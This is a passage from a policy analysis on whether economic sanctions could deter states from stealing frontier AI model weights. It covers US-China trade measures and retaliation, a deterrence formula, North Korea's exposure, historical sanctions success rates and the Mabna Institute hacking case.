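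A temporary fall in intrusions would still be valuable to an AI company. If each intrusion has a 1 percent chance of reaching a model's weights, sixty intrusions have about a 45 percent chance of at least one success, and ten have about a 10 percent chance. But if the thieves keep making ten attempts a month, they will have made sixty after six months, and the chance of at least one success will again be about 45 percent.

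### Minerals and the 2025 truce

In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its restrictions on chip technology, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026). The US Geological Survey had estimated in 2024 that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent.

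Rare earths gave China more leverage. These metals go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths.

The United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth metals and compounds in 2024, but a missing part can stop a factory. If a plant builds 1,000 cars a day at $40,000 each, and each car needs a $20 magnet, a shortage of $20,000 worth of magnets stops $40 million of output. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it could not get enough magnets. The Straits Times credits China's export controls with helping make Washington back down in the trade war.

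In September 2025, the United States extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The change affected an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone, according to Koren and Spicher (2026) in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*. China widened its rare-earth controls in October. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, and each side suspended its new measures for a year.

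Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes an exchange in which the United States suspended its ownership rule and China suspended its rare-earth restrictions. In November 2026 both governments extended the truce by two months. The ownership rule is now suspended through January 10, 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). While the rule is suspended, a listed Chinese company can buy through a subsidiary that is not itself listed. A network supplying chips for a stolen model could use the same gap.

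### How hard China hits back

China has retaliated much harder against some American measures than others:

| US measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| December 2024: wider controls on chip technology | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025: tariffs on most trading partners | Export licences for seven rare earths; 16 US organisations cut off from goods with military uses |
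| September 2025: ownership rule for the Entity List | Wider rare-earth controls |
| June 2026: Pentagon lists Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as military companies | Export bans on 10 US companies; ban on government purchases from 46 |
| Mid-2026: restrictions by US communications and homeland security agencies | Controls on drone parts; seven US organisations listed; investigation of imported office equipment |
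| October 2026: sanctions on five companies over Google's AI secrets | Draft rules for punishing foreigners who steal Chinese trade secrets |
| November 2026: limits on rented computing | Threat of countermeasures |

China's harshest responses followed measures that affected thousands of companies or whole industries. When the Pentagon named individual companies in June 2026, China mostly restricted defence contractors that sold little to China. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) suggests that China was trying to avoid a serious escalation. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called its August measures "generally restrained" and threatened more if Washington added restrictions.

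China also uses its own sanctions lists, mostly against companies with little to lose. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* counts 39 additions in 2025 to the list that freezes assets, 76 to the list of "unreliable" companies and 82 to the export control list. Many targets were arms makers that sell to Taiwan. WilmerHale considers the asset freezes largely symbolic.

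Washington could therefore plausibly sanction a few Chinese companies over a stolen model without losing its supply of rare earths. But all the mild responses in the table came after the Busan truce, when China had something to protect, and it might respond differently if the truce ended. Sanctions on a large Chinese bank or China's whole AI industry would also resemble the measures that provoked the harsher responses.

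### Partners with their own exposure

Many of the sanctions would work only if other governments joined, and most of those governments depend heavily on China. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calculated that about 70 percent of economies traded more with China than with the United States in 2023. When China responded to US tariffs in April 2025 by restricting rare-earth exports, the controls applied to every destination, so several European car-parts factories stopped work that June.

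The Dutch government had a similar experience with Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen whose Chinese owner was on the Entity List. In September 2025 the government took control of major decisions at the company, citing concerns about its management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of the chips the company made in Europe. The chips were simple and cheap, but the shortage forced Honda to cut production in North America. The Dutch government suspended its order on November 19, less than two months after issuing it.

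Partners can also profit by not joining American sanctions, because their companies can take the orders that American companies stop filling for a Chinese laboratory. A European government might block those sales if the laboratory had stolen from a European company, but it has less reason to do so when the victim is an American competitor, especially if the evidence is secret.

### Eight months without an addition

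After the Busan meeting, Washington stopped adding names to the Entity List. It had made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, according to Koren and Spicher, but made none between October 2025 and June 26, 2026, the longest gap since 2008. At the earlier pace, it would have made about seven rounds of additions in that time.

An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department did not publish the decisions. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, a Reuters report from June 2026, cites people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. An unpublished listing has no legal effect, and exporters cannot check for it.

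A frozen list also becomes less accurate. Koren and Spicher describe Tenco Technology, which Washington listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. The company changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS had to update the listing each time. Reuters' sources said dozens of Chinese companies identified in 2025 as selling restricted Nvidia chips to universities had also stayed off the list. Such sellers would be useful to any state that needed hardware for a stolen model.

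On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, to its trade blacklist, along with six related companies that it considered likely to divert AI chips. One of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which denied that Apex had diverted restricted chips. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. They acted only after a scandal over its links to Nvidia's chief executive and public criticism from members of Congress and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that all seven companies were in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, so Washington still avoided listing a company in mainland China that day.

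### The threats of 2026

In a White House memorandum in April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised that the administration would share information with American developers and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. The memorandum imposed no penalties, and Trump visited Beijing the following month.

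The threat became explicit in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported the warning on July 21. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quotes a post Bessent wrote on X that week, which said "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese companies' covert, large-scale distillation amounts to theft. Kratsios separately praised legitimate distillation as a way to make smaller, cheaper models. Washington was trying to punish covert copying without discouraging a technique that American companies use or banning the Chinese models that many of them run.

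China's Commerce Ministry replied on July 27, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), that the accusations lacked any evidence or legal basis, and that China would take all necessary measures if American action substantially harmed its interests. It also cited an appeal by nearly 200 American startups that did not want to lose access to Chinese open models. American sanctions could hurt these startups even if China did not retaliate.

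As of early December 2026, Washington does not appear to have sanctioned any Chinese company for distillation, though two actions came close. On October 19, it used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act against five Chinese companies over the alleged theft of trade secrets related to Google's AI technology. According to Steptoe, this was the act's second use and its first against Chinese companies. The Entity List additions in November concerned chips.

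The October sanctions are more relevant to stolen weights than the threats over distillation are, because a weights file is also a secret that a company guards. Washington imposed them a month before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. China promised a response and published its draft rules on trade secrets a week later, but on November 9 it agreed to extend the truce. The sanctions show that Washington will punish some AI theft by Chinese companies even during a truce. They are too recent to show whether such penalties deter anyone.

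The data-centre rule of November is harder to interpret as punishment, because its stated purpose was to close a gap in the chip controls, though Chinese companies felt its effects within days. In VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, a former Biden administration official, attributed the rule's timing to the Nvidia scandal. On the day Commerce announced the rule, Trump was asked how hard Washington should press Beijing and replied, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American pressure depends as much on scandals and summit dates as on what Chinese companies do.

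### When a threat goes unexecuted

A threat of sanctions can succeed without being carried out. Obama did not impose sanctions in 2015 because China had agreed to his demand. In 2026 China conceded nothing, and Moonshot reportedly moved on to distilling models from Google and Meta, so Bessent's threat looks more like a failure.

Failing to carry out one threat could weaken the next. Suppose Chinese officials think the American government is equally likely to be resolute, and carry out 80 percent of its threats, or to be mostly bluffing, and carry out 10 percent. They then expect it to act with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45 percent. If it does not act, the chance that it is resolute falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 18 percent. The expected probability that it will act next time falls to 23 percent, and to 13 percent after a second failure to act. Even if the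 thief is certain to be identified, sanctions would then have to cost it more than seven times what the model is worth to deter the theft, up from a little over twice at the start.

The political scientist Daryl Press disputes that reputation works this way. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), he studied crises before and during the Cold War and found that leaders judged threats mainly by their opponent's current power and interests, not its past behaviour. If he is right, Bessent's threat over distillation would do little to weaken the credibility of a later threat over stolen weights, because the theft would threaten American interests more. The October sanctions also give China some reason to treat distillation and the theft of weights differently.

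The delay could also have innocent explanations. Preparing a sanctions case takes time, and only about four months had passed since Bessent's warning. Congress was still considering its distillation bills, and the administration may have been saving the threat for trade talks. But a threat that can be traded for soybean purchases or rare earths is a weak deterrent, because the thief can expect to bargain its way out.

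Retaliation also makes large threats less credible. Suppose a ban on dealing with China's largest banks would cost China $200 billion, but Chinese officials see only a 1 percent chance that Washington would impose it. The expected cost is $2 billion. If smaller sanctions would cost China $5 billion and officials see a 60 percent chance that Washington would impose them, the expected cost is $3 billion. A government that wants to deter China should therefore prefer penalties it could impose during a trade truce, though even those may be too small if the model is worth much more to China.

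### China's complaint about double standards

China's Commerce Ministry makes a better case against sanctioning distillation than American officials usually admit. Distillation is a normal way to build AI models, and the ministry says many American companies have distilled Chinese ones. The American government has also published little of its evidence about Kimi K3. Foreign officials who see only a post on X and a joint advisory have good reason to ask for more evidence before supporting a penalty.

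The comparison with American companies is weaker where the Chinese developer has permitted distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows it, while Anthropic forbids customers from using Claude's outputs to build competing models. Moonshot is also accused of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, which a company with permission would not need.

American developers have taken material without permission too. Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and in 2025 agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit. Nobody proposed to freeze its assets or put it on a trade blacklist. An American official could reply that the authors were able to sue Anthropic in court, whereas an American company would struggle to enforce a judgment against Moonshot in China. This is a reasonable argument for some government role, but it does not explain why the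 penalty should be cutting a company off from American technology.

The complaint about common practice largely doesn't apply to weight theft, since no AI company openly breaks into a competitor's servers. But a different double standard remains. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers, and Der Spiegel reported in 2014 that the agency had obtained source code for Huawei's products. American officials defended such operations as spying for national security, not for profit. By that standard, the Chinese army could steal an American model for military use without breaking the 2015 agreement. China would accept a rule against stealing weights only if the rule also bound American intelligence agencies.

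### China as a member of the agreement

If China helped found the AI agreement, as the draft by Scher and colleagues proposes, its economic power would help the members. A smaller state that stole a model could not turn to China for chips or a market, and the United States would not have to worry about Chinese retaliation on that state's behalf. China's participation would also make an accusation more persuasive to governments that distrust American intelligence.

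China has enforced sanctions seriously when it wanted to. It accounts for well over 90 percent of North Korea's recorded trade, and its recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90 percent in 2018, after it voted for the UN's 2017 sanctions resolutions. Yet Chinese banks and traders have continued to launder North Korean money, and North Koreans still work in China. An agreement that relied on China would need to specify what China must do about its own banks and traders, and how the other members could check that it had done so.

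Sanctions would be much less useful if China itself stole a model, because it could block them in the draft's Executive Council. The main penalty left would be withdrawal, which the United States used in 2019 when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. But leaving an AI agreement over one stolen model would also release China from every limit it had accepted, so China might expect the United States to tolerate the theft.

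Under the agreement, members could respond in smaller steps. They could suspend chip sales to the organisation that held the stolen model, require extra inspections of its data centres, or reduce how much computing it may use without supervision. These penalties need not damage other trade between the two countries, so each government could threaten them with less fear of retaliation.

The founders could also renew the 2015 promise and extend it to weights stolen for any purpose, including military ones. Both governments have an interest in such a rule, since Chinese companies now have valuable unpublished models of their own. According to Steptoe, China's draft rules of October 2026 would let its Commerce Ministry ban foreign trade-secret thieves from trading with or investing in China, and lift the ban if they stopped or paid compensation. With similar laws on both sides, each government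 could punish the other's companies for the same act. A promise covering their intelligence services would be harder to verify, and the 2015 promise lasted at most three years.

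## Whether heavily sanctioned states can be deterred further

Governments hesitate to sanction China because so many economies depend on it. North Korea, by contrast, trades with few countries besides China and Russia, and most of the usual sanctions against it are already in force. If it stole a frontier model, other states might have little left to threaten it with. Whether they could still deter it depends on what it has left to lose, who could take that away, and how much it wants the model.

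### The thief's calculation

The simple test of deterrence, whether the expected penalty exceeds the model's value, leaves out the cost of the theft and combines two separate probabilities. In a fuller version, theft pays if

V − c > p × q × ΔS

- V is the model's value to the state.
- c is the cost of the operation.
- p is the probability that other states identify the thief.
- q is the probability that they then impose sanctions.
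- ΔS ("delta S") is the loss those sanctions would cause beyond what the state already suffers.

The right-hand side is the expected punishment. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction, which as a first approximation deters as much as a $100 fine that is certain to be imposed.

Vietnam illustrates the calculation for an open economy, though nothing suggests that it plans such a theft. It exported about $475 billion of goods in 2025, roughly $150 billion of them to the United States. If a coalition's sanctions halved those sales to the United States for two years, Vietnam would lose $75 billion in sales each year. Its lost income would be smaller, because it could sell some of the goods elsewhere and would spend less on imported parts. If a third of the lost sales is lost income, ΔS is $25 billion a year,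 or $50 billion in total.

North Korea's total recorded trade was about $2.7 billion in 2024, according to KOTRA, South Korea's trade agency. New sanctions might cut that by a tenth if China barely enforced them, or eliminate it if China closed the border. The table counts each dollar of lost trade as a dollar of loss. Apart from the trade figures, its numbers are illustrative.

| | Vietnam | North Korea, if China barely enforces | North Korea, if China stops all trade |
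|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the model minus cost (V − c) | $9.9 billion | $9.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Chance of identification (p) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of sanctions (q) | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Additional loss over two years (ΔS) | $50 billion | $0.54 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Expected punishment | $12.5 billion | $0.24 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Does theft pay? | No | Yes | Yes |

The United States is more likely to punish North Korea than Vietnam because it has fewer interests to protect in North Korea. But the higher probability of punishment (q) makes little difference because new sanctions would do so little additional harm (ΔS). If China barely enforces the sanctions, North Korea gains from theft even if the other sanctioning countries are certain to identify and punish it. If China would stop all trade with North Korea, that would deter it from stealing a model worth $2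 billion to it, but not one worth $10 billion.

The dollar figures probably understate the harm a full Chinese embargo would do to North Korea, which depends on China for oil and fertiliser. Losing them could threaten the government's hold on power. V, the value of the stolen model to the government, is even harder to estimate. A government that expects the model to protect it from attack may not give it up for any sum of money.

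False accusations weaken deterrence too. Stigler points out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because a person who may be punished anyway gains less by obeying the law. Suppose Vietnam thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being blamed for a theft even if it doesn't steal. Stealing then raises its chance of being blamed by only 40 percentage points, from 10 to 50 percent. The expected additional punishment falls from $12.5 billion to $10 billion, barely more than the gain.

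### North Korea's trade and its thefts

North Korea exported about $360 million of goods in 2024 and imported about $2.3 billion. North Korean hackers stole $1.34 billion of cryptocurrency that year, according to Chainalysis, nearly four times the country's recorded exports. In the first ten months of 2026 they stole $7.4 billion, according to TRM Labs. Authorities and companies froze, seized or returned $2.9 billion after the Binance theft, but the remaining $4.5 billion is still more than 12 times the country's 2024 exports.

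A further ban on exports would take little from North Korea. Its imports are more vulnerable, because stolen money is of limited use if the government cannot spend it on foreign goods. Trade records also omit smuggling and most arms sales to Russia, which outside estimates put in the billions of dollars since 2023. North Korea therefore has more trade to lose than customs figures suggest, but Russia controls much of it.

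### Marginal deterrence

Marginal deterrence is the extra discouragement that a heavier penalty provides against a worse act. Stigler gives two examples of what happens without it. If the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, it gives someone who has committed an assault no further reason not to kill. A thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000.

A state already under the maximum penalty for its nuclear weapons faces no further penalty for stealing a model. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, analyse an enforcer that monitors a range of acts at the same rate but can vary the punishment. They conclude that penalties for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm those acts cause, and that some very minor acts should be legal.

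Such a scale would set lighter sanctions for distillation than for weight theft. If a company expected the same blocking sanctions for both, sanctions would give it no reason to stop at distillation. A scale would also be useful after a theft, because a state that holds stolen weights can run them in secret, sell copies, or publish the file for anyone to download. Publication would do the most damage to an agreement limiting AI, since every other outsider could then get the model. If members imposed every available sanction when they discovered the theft, they would have none left to deter publication.

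This argument conflicts with the common advice to impose severe sanctions from the start. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* (2014), a Cato Unbound essay, the economist Gary Hufbauer recommends maximum impact at the outset because gradual pressure lets the target's government rally its people. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, also finds that gradual escalation and weak enforcement have allowed targets to adapt. This advice fits weight theft less well than it fits an attempt to reverse an invasion, because sanctions cannot return the stolen weights and the worst consequences may still be avoidable. Members could impose one severe penalty at once, such as a ban on dealing with the organisation that holds the model, and state explicitly that they are reserving others in case the model is sold or published.

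### What a sanctioned state still has

The usual reply to the marginal deterrence argument is that sanctions are almost never complete. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reviews a database of 1,547 sanctions cases from 1950 to 2023. Complete trade bans affected 3 percent of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s, but have affected less than 0.1 percent since 2003. Essentially every other country has some sanctions on North Korea, but few ban all trade with it.

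A heavily sanctioned country can still have a lot to lose. Russia exported more than $400 billion of goods in 2024, two years after the United States and Europe imposed thousands of sanctions on its companies and officials. China and India bought much of its oil. Further sanctions could do Russia enormous additional harm, but only if China and India took part.

North Korea has much less, though its remaining assets are not trivial:

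| What North Korea could still lose | Who could take it away | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil, which the UN sanctions permit up to a limit | China | China fears a collapse on its border |
| Recorded trade of about $2.7 billion a year | China | The same fear, and smuggling |
| Wages of workers abroad, $450 million to $800 million in 2025 | China and Russia | Employers want the labour |
| Arms sales and military technology | Russia | Russia has used the weapons in Ukraine |
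| Stolen cryptocurrency it has not yet spent | Exchanges and issuers | Bitcoin and ether have no issuer |
| The prospect of sanctions relief | The United States and the UN Security Council | North Korea may not believe the offer |

The prospect of sanctions relief has mattered to North Korea before. At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the United States supported lifting the main economic sanctions that the Security Council had imposed in 2016 and 2017. President Trump refused because North Korea would have kept its weapons and other nuclear sites. The offer is nonetheless good evidence that a state can live under severe sanctions for years and still strongly want them lifted.

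Iran had unusually little oil income left to lose in late 2026, because an American blockade had stopped nearly all its exports. A later deal that let it sell 1.5 million barrels a day again at $70 each would earn it about $38 billion a year. Threatening to withdraw that income would be a much stronger deterrent than threatening more sanctions during the blockade. ΔS can therefore change within months, and members would have to judge it when they make the threat.

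### How often sanctions work

In the best-known count of sanctions successes, Hufbauer and his co-authors examined 224 attempts to change another country's policy between 1914 and 2014 and judged that about a third succeeded. They counted an attempt as a success if the country imposing sanctions achieved at least part of its aim and the sanctions contributed substantially, but they did not count satisfying angry voters at home as a success.

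Sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of cases when the two countries had been on good terms, but in only 18 percent when they had been adversaries. They succeeded in 47 percent of cases against democracies and 27 percent against autocracies. Most of the partial successes against adversaries also involved military force or the threat of it. North Korea is both an adversary and an autocracy, so the average success rate of one in three is too optimistic for sanctions against it.

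Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined an earlier edition of the same study, which reported 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five of the 40. He argued that direct or indirect force had settled the dispute in 18 of the others, and he found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concession demanded. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were impossible to judge.

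Much of the disagreement is about what sanctions are supposed to do. Pape wanted to know whether they can change a country's political behaviour without force, so he excluded cases in which force was decisive. Members of an AI agreement who were prepared to destroy a thief's data centres would care whether sanctions and force worked together, which his count does not measure. He also excluded measures meant to weaken an enemy's military production, so he would not count a chip embargo as a success even if it achieved its aim of keeping a stolen model from running.

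*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases in which governments threatened or imposed sanctions. They imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. The outcome is known for 1,024 of the cases.

| Study | Definition of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer | Aim at least partly achieved, with a substantial contribution from sanctions | 34% |
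| Pape | Target conceded, and sanctions rather than force were responsible | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | Target gave in, partly or fully | 27% of all cases; 38% of those with known outcomes |
| Morgan and colleagues, broad | As above, plus negotiated settlements | 41% of all cases; 56% of those with known outcomes |

By the broad definition, threats succeeded in 262 cases without sanctions being imposed, or 46 percent of such cases, compared with a 37 percent success rate when sanctions followed. But almost half the cases in the collection were purely trade disputes. A government that lowers a tariff to avoid another tariff gives up much less than one that abandons a weapon, so these rates probably overstate how well threats would work over a stolen model.

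The studies also disagree about coalitions. Morgan and colleagues found that, under the strict definition, sanctions by several countries succeeded in 51 percent of cases and sanctions by one country in 31 percent. Hufbauer warns that large coalitions weaken their sanctions to reach agreement. Both can be right, because coalitions may form more easily when the target's conduct is especially unpopular and its chances of resisting are already poor. For an AI agreement, which countries join matters more than how many, since China alone would put more pressure on North Korea than twenty countries that sell it nothing.

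Targeted sanctions, which fall on individual companies and officials, may work even less often than broad ones. According to CNAS (2019), the academic consensus was that conventional trade and financial sanctions achieve some meaningful change in behaviour in about 40 percent of cases, and most targeted sanctions in about 20 percent. Governments would probably respond to a stolen model with targeted sanctions first, because they find them cheaper and easier to defend.

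Newer work mostly explains why economic damage so often fails to produce political results. According to Iacoviello, sanctions can succeed only if the sanctioning states can hurt the target while bearing their own losses, credibly promise to lift sanctions if it complies, and limit its access to other markets and technologies. North Korea has reason to doubt that sanctions would be lifted, and it can still trade with China and Russia. Sabatini and Isard (2025), writing for Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, add that competing goals and exaggerated language create expectations that sanctions cannot meet. A coalition that promised to make a thief "give back" a model would create such an expectation.

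### The selection effect

These success rates leave out states that never misbehaved because they feared the consequences. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) explained that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has a reason to concede as soon as it is threatened. The countries that actually come under sanctions are therefore disproportionately those that have decided they can bear them, which researchers call a selection effect.

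Suppose 100 states consider stealing a model, of which 80 depend heavily on trade with the coalition and 20 do not. The threat of sanctions persuades 70 of the dependent states not to try. The other 30 states steal the model, and sanctions later make three of them stop using it. An analyst who studies only imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 10 percent and miss the 70 thefts that the threat prevented.

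Drezner expected most successes to come at the threat stage. In the data that Morgan and colleagues published a decade later, 45 percent did, a substantial share but smaller than he expected. But the United States also has laws that make standing threats, for example to sanction any country that tests a nuclear weapon. The researchers generally began a case only when a country broke such a law, because counting every country that obeyed would have greatly exaggerated the power of threats. An AI agreement would make this same kind of standing threat.

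*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) tried to measure how the standing threat of sanctions affected nuclear weapons programmes. It used country data from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring penalties and the government began to apply them regularly. After that, sanctions failed to stop programmes already under way, but the threat of them deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting one. The countries that still tried were mostly insulated, inward-looking regimes, which is why the sanctions imposed on them seldom worked.

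Nicholas Miller of Brown University set out to explain why nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. Other possible causes include the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the end of the Cold War and better export controls. But Miller also found that more dependent countries were more likely to abstain, which fits his explanation better than it fits a general decline of interest in nuclear weapons.

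South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear programmes they had already begun, so pressure can work even after a programme has started. In January 1976 South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium, after American officials warned that it would endanger the country's whole relationship with the United States. Both governments relied on the United States for protection from a hostile neighbour as well as for trade. A coalition that could threaten only to stop buying a country's exports would have less influence than the United States had over South Korea and Taiwan.

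A nuclear programme takes years, which gives other governments time to notice it and threaten sanctions, but a theft of model weights may be over before they know of it. Governments must therefore announce the penalty before anyone attempts a theft. The penalty will mostly influence states that depend on the sanctioning coalition, so it is least likely to influence North Korea. Sanctions could still be worth having if they kept thirty other governments from stealing weights, so North Korea's behaviour is a poor measure of their value.

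The threat also has to be large enough. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* (Walentek et al., 2021) found that threats worked much better the more the sanctions would cost the target. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) argues that both sides also consider future disputes. A government that expects years of conflict with the United States may refuse even a small concession because it fears that Washington will use the advantage against it later. North Korea and Iran have good reason to expect such conflict, much more than Vietnam does.

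### The Mabna Institute

The closest test of sanctions for stealing knowledge involves the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company. In March 2018 the US Treasury froze any American assets of the institute and nine people associated with it, and prosecutors charged the nine with hacking. The Treasury acted under a 2015 order on malicious cyber activity, which could also cover a theft of model weights.

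According to the indictment, the hackers had been sending professors false emails since 2013 to steal their passwords. They broke into accounts at 144 American universities and 176 universities in 21 other countries, and took 31.5 terabytes of academic data. A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight would fit in that space about 31 times. Prosecutors said the institute worked partly for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It also sold stolen articles and access to university libraries through two websites.

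The sanctions did not stop the campaign. In August 2018 the security company Secureworks found new fake login pages for 76 universities in 14 countries and attributed them to a group it linked to the institute. In September 2019 it reported that the group had targeted at least 380 universities in more than 30 countries. Another company, Malwarebytes, described more attacks as the 2020 academic year began.

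Secureworks and Malwarebytes linked the later attacks to the group through similarities in web addresses and methods, so the people involved may have changed. The numbers from before and after the sanctions are not directly comparable, because prosecutors counted universities the hackers broke into, while Secureworks counted those they targeted. The group may have lost some customers or recruits because of the sanctions, but within five months it was carrying out the same kind of theft on a large scale.

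The inequality explains this fairly well. The hackers probably had few assets in the United States, and they risked arrest only if they travelled. Sanctions on one contractor added almost nothing to those the Iranian government already faced. The United States reimposed far heavier sanctions later in 2018 for reasons unrelated to the university hacking, so Iran could not have avoided them by telling the hackers to stop. China had much more to lose when it made its short-lived promise on commercial hacking in 2015.

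### Patrons and intermediaries

A coalition that can impose few losses on a state directly may be able to impose larger ones on those who help it. Miller's argument about dependence applies to China, which could threaten North Korea's trade in a way that Washington cannot. In a roundtable published by ISSF, an online forum on international security, scholars describe North Korea's nuclear success as a case that most theories of international relations failed to explain, and Miller has written about why.

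China's stricter enforcement of the UN sanctions helped halve North Korea's total trade in 2018, to about $2.8 billion. North Korea suspended its nuclear and long-range missile tests in April 2018 and sought a summit with Trump. But it had also just finished the tests it needed most, and it kept its weapons throughout. The episode therefore suggests only that Chinese pressure can make North Korea willing to negotiate.

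China would have to want to apply that pressure again. It would probably care more about a theft of Chinese weights than of American ones, and more about a model that could help attack Chinese networks than about one that wrote propaganda. Russia has also weakened China's leverage over North Korea, because Russia and China can each replace part of any support the other cuts. Russia signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea in June 2024, and the Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated from satellite images that Russia delivered more than a million barrels of oil that year, at least twice the annual UN limit on refined products.

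Private intermediaries are easier to deter than heavily sanctioned states because they have ordinary businesses to protect. Suppose a trader in Southeast Asia would earn $2 million by supplying North Korea with AI servers, but would lose a business worth $50 million if the Treasury cut it off from dollars. The deal is no longer worthwhile if the trader thinks the chance of being cut off is above 4 percent, whereas North Korea itself might ignore a penalty ten times as large.

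The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), a Washington institute that favours economic pressure on American adversaries, wants the United States to use secondary sanctions more aggressively against the networks that help Russia and Iran. But its own account shows that this approach has limits. Both countries learned by trial and error how to evade American sanctions, whose main failure was that they did not keep the means to wage war from them. Secondary sanctions may deter a trader with a large legitimate business from selling servers to North Korea, but North Korea can look for a trader that has no dollar accounts and charges more.

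Secondary sanctions may still be worth the effort in the case of a stolen model, because they can delay a state's purchase of AI chips and raise the price. Preventing the purchase is harder. An oil exporter needs buyers every week, so its network of intermediaries has to keep the oil moving for years, but a state that wants a few hundred chips needs only one successful deal, so sanctions would have to deter every capable supplier.

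### Relief, detection and a less valuable model

The coalition can also increase ΔS by giving the state something to lose. Suppose members offered North Korea sanctions relief worth $1 billion a year if it did not steal or use a restricted model. Over five years, a theft would put $5 billion at risk. With the chances of identification and punishment used earlier, that adds 0.5 × 0.9 × $5 billion = $2.25 billion to the expected punishment, more than nine times what the lightly enforced sanctions contributed. The relief would have to last long enough for North Korea to value it, and the abandoned nuclear deal with Iran gives any government reason to doubt that it would.

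Offering a state sanctions relief in return for not stealing models also encourages other states to threaten theft. Members could reduce this risk by offering the same terms to every country that joined the agreement or accepted its inspections, rather than to those that looked most dangerous. They would have to accept that relief gives North Korea more money for its other weapons.

Better detection helps much more against Vietnam than against North Korea. Raising p from 50 to 100 percent doubles the expected punishment in every column of the table, but where China barely enforces sanctions, that is an increase from only $0.24 billion to $0.49 billion. Stigler adds that the chance of catching a criminal rises with the number of crimes. If each offence carries a 10 percent chance of conviction, a criminal who commits ten has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being convicted at least once.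 Criminals therefore have an incentive to commit a few very large thefts. That favours a weight thief, who may need to succeed only once, over a company that distils.

The other approach is to reduce V − c, which works on any thief, sanctioned or not. Developers can raise c with better security, and Stigler notes that owners of valuable property already do much of their own policing. Better security also makes an attempt more likely to fail. If one attempt in ten succeeds, trying to steal a $10 billion model is worth $1 billion on average before costs, so much smaller penalties can make a difference.

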